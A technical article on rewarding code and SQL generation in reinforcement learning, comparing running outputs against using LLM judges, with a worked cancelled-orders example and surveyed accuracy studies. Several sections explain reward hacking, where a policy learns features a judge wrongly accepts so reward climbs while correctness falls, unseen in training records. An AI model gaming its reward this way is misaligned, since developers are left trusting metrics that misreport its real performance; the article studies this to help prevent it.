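# Running the Code or Asking a Model: Execution Rewards and LLM-Judge Rewards for Generated Code and SQL

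## How a score trains a model, and what a wrong score does

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt a task, giving each attempt a numerical score called a reward, and adjusting the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers use it to improve language models that write programs or do text-to-SQL, which means turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language of databases. For code and SQL, the reward usually comes from one of two sources. An execution reward comes from running the attempt on a real system and checking the result. An LLM-judge reward comes from a language model that is prompted to decide whether the attempt is correct by reading it, without running it.

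Execution takes more work to set up than a judge, because somebody has to provide a working database or a suite of tests, along with a known right answer to compare with. A judge needs little more than a prompt. *From Code to Courtroom* (2025), a paper on language models as judges of software, lists not having to run the code as the first difference between these judges and older ways of grading code. Both methods produce false accepts, which reward wrong outputs, and false rejects, which withhold the reward from correct ones. How these mistakes affect the model depends on how training uses rewards to change it, which a small constructed example illustrates.

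### Cancelled orders

A shop keeps its orders in one table. The status column holds a code: S for shipped, P for pending, X for cancelled.

| order_id | customer_id | status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | S |
| 2 | 101 | X |
| 3 | 102 | X |
| 4 | 103 | P |
| 5 | 104 | S |
| 6 | 104 | S |

The question is: how many customers placed an order that was not cancelled? The answer is three (101, 103 and 104), since customer 102's only order has the code X. This query gets it right:

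```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) FROM orders WHERE status <> 'X';
```

This one returns 4:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) FROM orders WHERE status <> 'cancelled';
```

No row contains the word "cancelled", so the filter removes nothing and customer 102 stays in the count. The query is otherwise good. It runs, counts each customer once instead of counting orders, and follows the wording of the question more closely than the correct query does. The schema, which lists the tables and columns with their types, shows that status is a text column but not which text it contains. A reader who has only the schema would take 'X' for a guess and 'cancelled' for a careful reading of the question, but the rows show which value is correct.

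Real databases often store values in ways that the question and the column names don't reveal. Nan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DIVER*, used BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark with realistic databases and expert-written hints for the questions. Without the hints, the accuracy of models of several sizes fell by over 10%. In one example, the database stores "state special school" as "SSS". They argue that a larger model does not close the gap, because the obstacle is missing access to the stored values, not weak reasoning. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Bootstrapping Semantic Layer from Execution for Text-to-SQL*, describe a table of race results whose final_time column holds the winner's full time (25:38.426) but only the runner-up's gap to the winner (+1.430). The column's name doesn't indicate this, but printing two rows reveals it. Both papers are about models that write queries,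 but a judge that reads queries without the database lacks the same facts.

### From eight attempts to one update

Training on the shop's question starts from a prompt that contains the question and the schema. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and each complete attempt it makes a rollout. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides a training iteration into four steps. First, the policy generates a group of independent rollouts for the same prompt. Second, a grader gives each rollout a reward, which in the simplest case is 1 or 0. Third, the training program compares each reward with the others in the group. Fourth, it changes the policy's weights to make better-than-average rollouts more probable and worse-than-average ones less probable.

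The comparison in the third step is the mark of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The earlier standard method, PPO, trained a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

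```
A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)
```

where std is the standard deviation, the spread of the rewards. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 outputs per question and scored them with a reward model, a network that its developers trained specifically to rate outputs. The formula works with any source of scores. Fetanat (2026), in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, used groups of eight and fed the same formula with test results in some runs and judges' verdicts in others.

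In its bare form the update moves the weights by

```
Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σ A_i · ∇ log π(y_i | x)
```

Here π(y_i | x) is the probability that the policy gives to rollout y_i on prompt x, the gradient ∇ points in the direction that raises this probability, and η is the step size. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction. Every token in a rollout shares the same advantage, so if one bad filter gives a query a negative advantage, the update pushes down the probability of the correct parts too. Full GRPO also limits how much an update can improve the training objective by changing a token's probability, and it adds a penalty, the KL term, for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from.

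Suppose the policy writes eight queries for the shop. Two happen to use the code X and are correct, and the other six are wrong. An execution reward gives each correct query 1 and each wrong one 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct query (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact figures depend on a convention. Using G − 1 instead of G in the standard deviation changes them to +1.62 and −0.54, but the signs stay the same.

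Advantages are relative, which matters when designing rewards. Kulkarni and Srikumar (2025), in *Reinforcing Code Generation*, trained the seven-billion-parameter model SQLCoder-7B by running its queries on a live MariaDB database and comparing the results with known answers. A query that failed to run scored −100. One that ran scored 1, plus up to 100 for partial overlap with the right answer and a bonus of 1,000 for an exact match. Training raised the share of exactly right answers from 31.49% to 49.83%. But each group held only two candidates, and the formula gives advantages of +1 and −1 for any two unequal rewards, so the advantages depended only on which candidate scored higher, not on by how much.

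When all the rewards in a group are equal, they don't show the policy which answers were better. If a grader accepts all eight of the shop's queries, the mean is 1, every difference from it is zero, and so is every advantage. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, recomputed the advantages for 24,998 groups of eight solutions to mathematics problems, under four rule-based answer checkers, and found uniform rewards in 65 to 67% of the groups. Xin notes that the policy can still change when the advantages are zero, because the KL term pulls it back toward its reference model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of faulty graders, reports that a GRPO variant named DAPO discards such groups. With a perfect grader, a uniform group means that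 the policy always fails on the prompt or has already mastered it. With a lenient judge, a uniform group may hold two right queries and six wrong ones, and the policy doesn't learn to prefer the right ones.

### What the grader has in front of it

An execution reward for the shop runs each query and compares its result with that of a reference query, which the dataset treats as correct. The results here are 4 and 3, so the fluent but wrong query fails. Kulkarni and Srikumar state the assumption behind this reward, that if the answer is correct, so is the code. This does not always hold. If order 3 were deleted from the table, both queries would return 3, and the wrong one would earn full reward, a false accept from execution itself.

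Judges differ in how much information they get. At a minimum, a judge sees the question and the output, and for SQL usually the schema too. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a benchmark for judges of code, notes that a judge in this position must rely on its internal knowledge. That is enough to catch some mistakes from the text alone, such as a query that counts orders when the question asks for customers. But a judge cannot work out by reasoning whether the shop's software writes 'X' or 'cancelled' into a column, because that is a fact about one database.

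A reference answer can help the judge. The reference query contains the condition `<> 'X'`, so a judge that compares the two texts can detect that the query being graded filters on something else, even without information about what X stands for. The judge must still determine whether the difference matters, because a query with `status IN ('S', 'P')` also looks different from the reference but is correct on this table. *CodeJudgeBench* predicts that a reference will anchor the verdict, but *From Code to Courtroom* cites earlier work in which references did not generally improve the grading of code.

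Some judges also receive the result of running the generated code or SQL, which other software executes. *MARS-SQL* (2025), a text-to-SQL system, uses such a judge as a baseline for choosing among candidate queries. The judge receives each candidate's reasoning, SQL and execution output, but no reference. *FlinkEval* (2026), a test set for queries over streaming data, gives its judges the question, the table definitions, and both the reference and predicted queries with their outputs. Two judges answer pass, maybe or fail, and *FlinkEval* uses a third model when they disagree.

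An execution result helps a judge when something about it looks wrong. *SERL-SQL* (2026) records an error like the shop's, in which a model failed to translate ordinary words into the database's codes and its query returned nothing. An empty result gives a judge reason to suspect the query. The shop's wrong query returns 4, an ordinary number of customers, and a judge without the reference result of 3 has nothing to compare it with. Showing results can also do harm. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) traces one kind of wrong verdict to the judge's inspection of result rows, which led it to apply criteria that were not in its instructions. Removing the rows from the prompt fixed the problem.

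### The same eight queries under a judge

Suppose a judge is given only the question and the schema to score the shop's eight rollouts. It accepts one of the two correct queries, rejects the other because neither the question nor the schema explains the code 'X', and accepts two of the six wrong ones. Three of the eight rewards are now 1, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484.

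| Rollouts | Execution reward | Advantage | Judge's reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct query (1) | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.29 |
| Correct query (1) | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −0.77 |
| Wrong queries (2) | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.29 |
| Wrong queries (4) | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.77 |

With the judge's scores, the update makes one correct query less likely and two wrong ones more likely. Overall, it still favors correct queries, but less strongly. Their advantages sum to +0.52, about a seventh of the +3.46 under execution. The wrong queries' advantages sum to −0.52 with the judge and −3.46 under execution.

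Why it comes out positive takes three lines of algebra. Let t be the true-accept rate, the probability that the grader accepts a correct rollout, and f the false-accept rate, the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Rewards are 1 or 0, so an expected reward is just a probability of acceptance:

```
expected reward of a correct rollout = t
expected reward of a wrong rollout   = f
gap between them                     = t − f
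```

The false-reject rate is 1 − t, so the gap t − f equals 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, which statisticians call Youden's index. Subtracting the group's mean doesn't change the gap, because it lowers the scores of correct and wrong rollouts by the same amount. Dividing by the standard deviation σ makes the expected difference in advantage (t − f)/σ, the form that Rad and colleagues derive. In the table, the judge accepted one of two correct queries and two of six wrong ones, so t − f is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and dividing by 0.484 gives 0.34. The average advantage is +0.26 for the correct queries and −0.09 for the wrong ones, which matches that difference, allowing for rounding. For execution, t − f is 1 and σ is 0.433, so the difference is 2.31.

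When t − f is positive, updates on average favour correct outputs. When it is zero, the grader accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate, and the policy drifts. When it is negative, the policy gets worse the longer it trains. Rad and colleagues found the same turning point when they corrupted the rewards of a model learning to write Python.

Analyses disagree about how much harm grading errors do when t is above f. Rad and colleagues find that the policy still reaches the same final accuracy as it would with a perfect grader, only later. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) derive the same factor of 1 minus both error rates, but prove that the policy settles at a strictly lower accuracy. The results differ mainly because Rad and colleagues leave the KL penalty out of their basic model, while El Mansouri and colleagues include it. With the penalty, training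 stops improving when the push from the reward balances the pull back to the reference model, and grading errors weaken the push but leave the pull unchanged. GRPO as first published includes the penalty, so it is safer to plan for the lower final accuracy. A fixed training budget has a similar effect, because a policy that learns more slowly has learned less by the time the budget runs out.

### When correct answers are rare

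The gap t − f does not depend on how often the policy succeeds. The make-up of the accepted rollouts does. If a share p of all rollouts is correct, then

```
share of accepted rollouts that are correct = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)
```

A judge with t = 0.8 and f = 0.3 accepts 80% of correct queries and 30% of wrong ones. When 25% of the shop's rollouts are correct, the correct queries it accepts make up 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 of all rollouts and the wrong ones make up 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225, so 47% of the queries it rewards are correct. When only 5% of rollouts are correct, these shares are 0.04 and 0.285, and the figure falls to 12%. The judge's error rates are the same in both cases, but it accepts more wrong queries in the second because more of the rollouts are wrong.

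Xu, He and colleagues (2026) report measurements in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* that show the effect almost in isolation. They graded programs by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with the public tests of two collections of programming problems. The tests caught similar shares of the wrong programs, 91.3% on CodeContests and 87.9% on the harder TACO, and by construction never rejected a right one. Yet 20.7% of the accepted programs were wrong on CodeContests and 64.5% on TACO. The formula implies that about 25% of the model's programs were right on CodeContests and 6% on TACO, which accounts for most of the difference. In mathematics, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had human experts recheck answers that an automatic verifier had passed. The experts found that 28% of the passed answers were wrong where two attempts were enough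 to get both a pass and a failure, and 49% where it took five to eight.

Training can still improve the policy when only 12% of accepted rollouts are correct. Correct queries make up just 5% of all rollouts, so acceptance still favours them, as it does whenever t − f is positive. Wrong scores do harm in two other ways, one of which is through the division by σ. When the policy succeeds one time in twenty, a perfect grader's rewards are nearly all zero and have a spread of 0.22. After the division, the gap between correct and incorrect rollouts is 1/0.22, or about 4.6. The judge with rates of 0.8 and 0.3 accepts about a third of all rollouts, so its rewards have a spread of 0.47 and the gap is on average only 0.5/0.47, or about 1.1. That is 23% of the perfect grader's gap, compared with 44% when the policy succeeds one time in four.

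Judge errors also affect groups with no correct rollout. At a success rate of one in twenty, about 66% of groups of eight have none. An execution reward with no errors scores all eight rollouts zero, so their advantages are zero too. If the judge's errors are independent, it gives a mixture of ones and zeros in 94% of these groups, and the policy moves toward whichever wrong queries it accepted. If those were different wrong queries each time, the movements would largely cancel over many groups.

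### Errors that a policy can learn

Whether errors cancel depends on whether they are random or systematic. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is truly correct, and on nothing else about the question or the output. Reversing one verdict in ten by chance, for example, produces random errors. Their rates stay constant throughout training, and they contain no pattern for the policy to learn. An error is systematic if it depends on what the question or output contains, such as a keyword, a format, or a number close to the right one. Its rates can change during training because the policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature.

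A policy can often get around systematic false rejects. If a grader rejects correct answers in one format, the policy shifts to another format after some delay. This requires a correct output that the grader will accept, and the shop example may not have one, because every correct query has to mention the codes in some way and a judge that rejects unexplained codes will reject them all. Systematic false accepts are more dangerous because producing more of them raises the policy's reward. Raising the reward without doing the task it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. It requires no intent, since the update formula alone can produce it.

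The shop example shows how decent average error rates can hide this problem. Suppose that 25% of rollouts are correct, 15% filter on 'cancelled', and 60% contain obvious blunders. The judge accepts half of the correct queries, all of the 'cancelled' ones and none of the blunders. Its true-accept rate is 0.5 and its false-accept rate is 15/75, or 0.2, so t − f is +0.3, which looks fine. The average reward is 0.275. Correct queries receive 0.5 on average, so they become more common at first, but 'cancelled' queries receive 1 and spread faster. Suppose that the mix later becomes 25% correct, 60% 'cancelled' and 15% blunders. The judge still accepts each kind of query at the same rate, but its overall false-accept rate is now 60/75, or 0.8, and t − f is −0.3. The average reward has risen to 0.725. Correct queries still receive 0.5, which is now below average, so further updates tend to make them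 rarer.

This is why an error rate measured before training can be a poor predictor of how training will go. Egashira and colleagues planted known kinds of errors in the grader of an arithmetic task, and the effects ranged from delayed learning to an early plateau to complete collapse. In one case, training collapsed even though the false-accept rate was very low at the start. The outcome depended on whether the policy could easily learn the feature that triggered the error, and whether that feature came at the expense of correct work. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

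Averaging over a larger group does not remove such errors either. All eight rollouts in a group answer the same prompt, and in the shop they all run into the same undocumented code. Xin measured a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors within a group of eight, which makes the eight verdicts worth about 1.7 independent ones. Part of that correlation may arise because some prompts are harder than others, an effect Xin did not try to separate out. The checkers also compared mathematical answers, not SQL, but the mechanism carries over easily to a judge that is missing one fact about a database.

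The problem can't be seen in the training records either. In the shop example, they would show the average reward rising from 0.275 to 0.725, as it could if the model were really improving. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives the conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls, and shows that the observations available during training are generally not enough to detect the errors the grader accepts. The paper's remedy is to audit some of the outputs for true correctness and add a correction to the update based on the audits. This works at a given point in training only if the correction outweighs the pressure toward errors from the grader's own reward.

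## How accurately models grade code and SQL they cannot run

Researchers can measure a judge's true-accept rate t and false-accept rate f before training starts. They collect programs or queries whose correctness they know from tests, simulation or human experts, ask the judge for a verdict on each, and count the mistakes. The gap t − f ranges from about 0.1 in one study, where the judge is nearly useless, to 0.95 in others, where it is excellent. Differences between older and newer models explain part of this spread. Much of the rest comes from the task and from whether the judge's prompt contains the facts needed to decide the answer.

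### Verdicts on code

The lowest figures come from models that are now several generations old. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, the strongest being OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo. Each judged 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, most written by the same eight models and the rest by people. The prompt contained a task description, the function's signature (its name, inputs and outputs) and the code, but no correct solution to compare with. The researchers got the true labels by running each problem's tests, after discarding problems whose tests a dummy function could pass.

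GPT-4-turbo accepted 72% of the correct Java functions and 50% of the wrong ones. On Python, it accepted 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the wrong ones. The difference, t − f, is 0.22 for Java and 0.11 for Python.

Models that write out long reasoning before they answer judge code much more accurately than models that don't. *CodeJudgeBench* tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of answers to competitive programming problems. In its code generation task, the judge reads a problem and two programs, then picks the program it thinks is correct. One program passes all the tests and the other fails at least one, so guessing would score 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge in the study, scored 82%, and Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, scored 71%. Judges without long reasoning scored only slightly better than guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 58%, and Self-Taught-70B scored 57%, even though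 Meta trained it specifically to judge and it is almost nine times the size of Qwen3-8B.

Swapping the order of the two programs changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14%, although order should not affect the verdict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to pick whichever program came second. On code generation, Qwen3-32B was more accurate when the correct program came first, but on code repair it was more accurate when the correct program came second. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least sensitive to order. The accuracy figures given earlier are averages over both orders, so they don't show these differences.

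When a judge scores one program at a time, presentation order can't affect the result, and the scores can serve directly as GRPO rewards. *CodeJudgeBench* tested this approach with scores from 1 to 5 on pairs of one correct and one wrong program, and found that about half of the pairs ended in ties. Qwen3-14B scored the correct program higher in 45.5% of pairs, scored the wrong program higher in 7.6%, and tied them in 46.9%. When it gave the two programs different scores, it was right 86% of the time. In training, a judge like this would often give the policy no signal about which program is better, and would less often give it a wrong signal. Other judges were worse. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored the wrong program higher more often (31%) than the correct one (21%).

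By late 2026, LLM judges rarely missed a bug in a short program. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, gave six current models, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, short Python and Java programs with their written requirements and asked whether each program met them. The strongest public tests for each task determined which programs counted as correct. When asked only for a verdict, the models together accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 10.6% of the correct ones.

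Many of those rejections were right. Farrag ran new inputs on the rejected programs and found dozens that violated their requirements in ways the tests had missed, such as integer overflow in Java. In 29 of 39 such cases, a model that rejected the program had already named the defect. With corrected labels, the false rejection rate fell to 3.7%, so t − f was about 0.95. This correction somewhat favors the judges, because the search for hidden defects concentrated on programs they had rejected.

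Easier programs may explain part of the improvement over GPT-4-turbo. Most of the programs come from HumanEval and MBPP, collections of short exercises that have been public since 2021, and current models may have seen the solutions in training. But Farrag was repeating an experiment by Jin and Chen, with the same programs, prompt and scoring. Jin and Chen's five earlier models had rejected an average of 41.9% of the programs labelled correct, while the six newer models rejected 14.9%.

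Some recent judges are less accurate. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 models a specification and one module of Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, and asked whether the module was correct. The set has 114 correct modules and 114 buggy ones, labeled by simulation, and most of the bugs are real failures of code-writing models. Eleven of the 12 judges accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but they rejected between 2% (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 59% (GPT-4.1) of the correct ones. Larger models did not always do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 11% of the correct modules, compared with 2% for the smaller Haiku. Mahmud read the rejections and found that judges had misapplied language rules, objected to legal but unfashionable constructs, and invented requirements.

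These figures also depend on which model wrote the code. Twelve of the judges in *CodeJudgeBench* averaged 79% on pairs of programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% on pairs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The bugs in Mahmud's set come mainly from Qwen2.5-Coder, an older and weaker family of models, and a stronger model's mistakes might be harder to spot. An error rate measured on one model's code may therefore not hold for another's.

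### Verdicts on SQL

A wrong SQL query often runs without an error and returns a believable answer. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025) collects 999 such queries and calls their errors semantic because the queries do not match the intent of the question. Text-to-SQL models produced these queries on BIRD, and the paper sorts the errors into nine main categories. Mistakes in functions and clauses are among the rarer ones, but a single wrong function can change the meaning of the whole query. A judge of SQL has to detect semantic errors, since a database engine will report most of the cruder ones itself.

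*Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) measured how well Gemini 2.5 Pro grades SQL without a reference query or access to the live database. A strong text-to-SQL system wrote queries to answer questions from the BIRD, Spider and KaggleDBQA benchmarks. A query counted as correct if its result matched the reference query's result. The paper compared three ways of checking the queries.

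Direct critique, the plain LLM judge, receives the question, the query and the schema, and answers "correct" or "incorrect". It rejected 6.2% of the correct queries but accepted 77.5% of the wrong ones.

Round-trip critique uses two model calls. The first translates the query back into a question without the original as input, and the second rates how well the two questions match. If the query counts orders when the user asked about customers, the translated question should be about orders and so differ from the original. This check accepted 65.8% of the wrong queries and rejected 15.8% of the correct ones.

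Synthetic execution runs the query on made-up data. The model writes a small database that fits the schema, and the answer the question should have on it. Ordinary software then runs the query on that database and compares the result with the model's answer. This method accepted 59.5% of the wrong queries and rejected 16.9% of the correct ones.

The table puts these results beside the ones for code. "Correct accepted" is t and "wrong accepted" is f.

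| Study and judge | Outputs graded | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | t − f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo | Java functions | 72% | 50% | 0.22 |
| Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo | Python functions | 46% | 35% | 0.11 |
| Farrag, six models, corrected labels | Short Python and Java programs | 96.3% | 1.0% | 0.95 |
| Mahmud, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Verilog modules | 98.2% | 3.5% | 0.95 |
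| Mahmud, GPT-4.1 | Verilog modules | 41.2% | 1.8% | 0.39 |
| Alrashed and colleagues, direct critique | SQL queries | 93.8% | 77.5% | 0.16 |
| Alrashed and colleagues, round trip | SQL queries | 84.2% | 65.8% | 0.18 |
| Alrashed and colleagues, synthetic execution | SQL queries | 83.1% | 59.5% | 0.24 |

The recent code judges err by rejecting correct code, while the SQL judge errs by accepting incorrect queries. The difference matters most when correct answers are rare. If 5% of a policy's rollouts are correct, then with GPT-4.1's error rates on Verilog, 55% of the accepted rollouts would be correct, even though the judge rejects most correct ones. With the error rates for direct critique of SQL, only 6% of the accepted rollouts would be correct.

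The text-to-SQL system in the study was right far more often than that, on 73.0% of the questions. Direct critique added little, as 76.4% of the queries it accepted were correct. Accepting a query only if all three checks accepted it raised the figure to 83.1% but discarded about 41% of all the answers.

The true error rates are probably lower than the measured ones, because some of the benchmarks' reference queries are wrong, which makes some of the study's labels wrong too. Alrashed and colleagues inspected 90 reference queries that synthetic execution had rejected and found 63 of them faulty. From this sample, they estimate that synthetic execution actually accepts about 41% of wrong queries and rejects about 4% of correct ones. They give no such estimate for direct critique. It was scored against the same faulty labels, so its 77.5% is probably too high as well, but the true figure would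 have to be much lower to be close to the results for code.

A newer model might also do better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which dates from 2025. But Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on *CodeJudgeBench*, so a general inability to read code does not explain its results on SQL.

### What a reference query adds

In a well-known result that seems to point the other way, an LLM judge for SQL agreed with human experts better than execution did (*FLEX*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025). The test used 200 queries that two text-to-SQL systems had written for BIRD. Half returned the same result as the reference query, and half returned a different one. Three SQL experts decided which queries answered their questions. The standard method, comparing results, agreed with the experts on 81% of the queries, while FLEX, using GPT-4o as the judge, agreed on 93.5%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 100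 for perfect agreement, was 62 for comparing results and 87 for FLEX.

The FLEX judge had much more information than a judge that reads only a question and a query. Its prompt included the schema, BIRD's expert hints, the reference query and a list of things to check. FLEX first runs both queries, then picks one of two prompts depending on whether the results match. If the results differ, the judge sees both and decides whether the difference is acceptable, such as name columns in a different order, or whether the reference itself is wrong. If they match, the prompt omits them, and the judge checks whether the query has a logical flaw that doesn't show up on this database. Kim and colleagues found that showing matching results made GPT-4o more likely to approve flawed queries.

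They also removed one input at a time. Without the user's question, GPT-4o still agreed with the experts on 90% of the queries. Without the reference query and its result, agreement fell to 64% and kappa to 29, and the judge did far worse than a comparison of execution results.

That ablation makes FLEX consistent with the other studies. In the version that beats execution, the judge receives a trusted reference query and execution results, and it corrects the mistakes made by comparing results alone. The judges in the table receive neither. A reference without execution results is not enough, though. Kim and colleagues also tested LLM-SQL-Solver, an earlier method in which GPT-4o compares the generated query with the reference given only the schema. It agreed with the experts on 76.5% of the queries, fewer than plain execution matching did.

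For training, FLEX suggests using a judge to review an execution reward. It gives no support for dropping the database.

### Why reading is harder than running

A computer executes every step of a program it runs, but a judge has to work out in text what those steps would do, and it can skip one or get it wrong. Crupi and colleagues read samples of the mistakes made by their eight judges. In 37% of the false accepts, the judge missed wrong behaviour, such as the lack of a null check that the description required. The most common cause of false rejects, at 33%, was hallucination, where the judge reported faults in statements that were not in the function or reported something missing when it was there.

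Simulating a program requires writing out intermediate steps, which is a plausible reason why reasoning models judge better. Mahmud tested this almost directly. The standard prompt asked for a verdict first and a reason afterwards. In 15 responses, the model's explanation traced the logic and reached the opposite conclusion from its verdict. Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points across three weaker judges. Telling the model to trace the circuit step by step did not help while the verdict still came first. With both changes, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%.

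Asking the same judge several times did not help. Mahmud took the majority of five answers per module from each of three models, and accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. All five answers agreed on 93 to 94% of the modules, so the errors were mostly systematic.

*CodeJudgeBench* includes a task that comes close to pure simulation. The judge reads a problem and two test cases, each an input with a proposed output, and picks the one whose output is correct. Most judges did worse on this task than at choosing between programs. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71% to 54%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by less than three points. The drops may reflect difficulty with simulation, but *CodeJudgeBench* suggests that models see fewer such tasks in training and have less context to go on. The data are consistent with both explanations.

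For SQL, better simulation cannot make up for rows the judge cannot see. In an example Alrashed and colleagues take from BIRD, the question asks how many cities there are in Orange County, Virginia. One query counts the entries in the city column and another counts the distinct ones. Both return the same number for Orange County, but for Loudoun County the table has 36 rows and only 16 different cities. The column's name does not show whether cities repeat. Missing values cause a similar problem. For a question about the average height of neutral superheroes, one of the study's invented databases recorded unknown heights as −1, which would lower a plain average. A judge cannot tell whether a query should filter out such values unless it knows how the real table records them.

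Synthetic execution does not solve this problem. In the shop example from the previous section, a model that invents rows for the orders table may well write "cancelled" in the status column. On those rows, the wrong query would return the right answer, and the correct query, which filters for 'X', would fail. Invented data can expose faulty logic, but its values come from the model and may not match those in the real database.

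Hidden data only partly explains the lenient verdicts. Alrashed and colleagues gave their judge a schema with column descriptions, example values and statistics such as the number of unique values, and it still accepted most of the wrong queries. They also examined ten wrong queries that had passed both round-trip critique and synthetic execution. The main problems were missing columns that the user had asked for and filters that were too broad because they used OR instead of AND. A careful reader could notice both by comparing the query with the question.

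Judges may overlook such slips because the rest of the query looks right. Several experiments show that appearance affects verdicts. Crupi and colleagues took functions that GPT-4-turbo had correctly accepted and rewrote them without changing what they do, for example by renaming a variable or turning one kind of loop into another. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. The 2026 version of *CodeJudgeBench* reports that misleading comments and variable names also sway judges. A judge that writes test cases gains no new evidence unless something runs them, and Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* that such biases persist even when the prompt tells the judge to write tests before scoring.

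LLM judges may be more likely to miss bugs written by models than artificial ones. On 42 circuit designs, Mahmud compared real bugs from code-writing models with artificial bugs made by changing a single operator in a correct module. The 12 judges together missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 artificial ones. Mahmud suggests that an artificial bug is one visibly odd token, whereas a model's bug sits in code that the model generated to look right. A policy's bugs in training are also model-written, so a judge that does well on artificial bugs may do worse on rollouts.

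### Grading one's own work

A developer can save money by using the same model as policy and judge, but the judge may then favour its own outputs, a bias called self-preference. This bias is difficult to measure because a judge that gives its own answers higher scores may be scoring better answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares each score with a separate "gold" judgment of the same answer and counts only the excess as bias.

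A judge can still appear to favour its own answers even if it treats every author alike, because its wrong answers come mostly from problems it can't solve. Suppose that a judge catches 90% of wrong answers to problems it can solve and 40% of wrong answers to problems it can't. It then catches about 40% of its own wrong answers. If another model's wrong answers are split evenly between the two kinds of problem, the judge catches 65% of those. The 25-point gap comes from the mix of problems, not from who wrote the answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes a related criticism of earlier work, which often found that judges are better at grading tasks they are good at, but did not separate this effect from the reported bias.

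Direct evidence on whether judges favor their own code is mixed. Crupi and colleagues subtracted the share of functions that were correct from the share that the judge accepted. When GPT-4-turbo judged Java functions, the excess was 0.41 for its own and between 0.19 and 0.35 for those of the other seven models. The difference was statistically significant, but the effect size was negligible, and the other judges showed no preference for their own code.

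The same measure was −0.47 for functions written by people, which overstates any bias against human code because the study kept only problems whose human-written solution passed the tests. A judge could therefore underrate those solutions but never overrate them. GPT-4-turbo accepted 53% of the human functions, all of which were correct. It accepted 72% of all correct Java functions, including the human ones, so it must have accepted an even higher share of the correct functions written by models. Crupi and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because human code looks less natural to a model. The human functions may also have been harder to judge, because they cover every problem in the set, while the models' correct functions cover only the problems that a model solved.

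In a stricter *CodeJudgeBench* task, the judge succeeds only if it prefers the correct program to every wrong one for the same problem. On programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 82%, ahead of Claude 4 Sonnet's 73%. On its own programs, Gemini scored 42%, behind Claude 4 Sonnet's 44%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came last of all the judges on its own programs but beat three others on Gemini's. Both models did worse on their own programs than their results on the other's would suggest. This is weak evidence, since the programs came from only two models and the scores have no margins of error.

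Familiar style could also explain such results, since a model's own text is predictable to it and it may rate predictable text highly. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) checked this by comparing only outputs that were similarly predictable to the judge. On LiveCodeBench coding problems, self-preference persisted among the most predictable outputs, with a ratio of 1.48 (1 would mean no preference). The ratio was 1.88 when the judge recognised an output as its own.

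A model probably grades its own code somewhat less reliably than another model's, though the studies here don't establish by how much. For training, the cause makes little difference, because favouritism and shared blind spots both raise the false-accept rate on the policy's own outputs. Alrashed and colleagues run their judge as a fresh instance, without the conversation that produced the query, so that it doesn't simply confirm its earlier reasoning. But a fresh copy of the same model would still grade the query as if the shop wrote "cancelled" in its status column.

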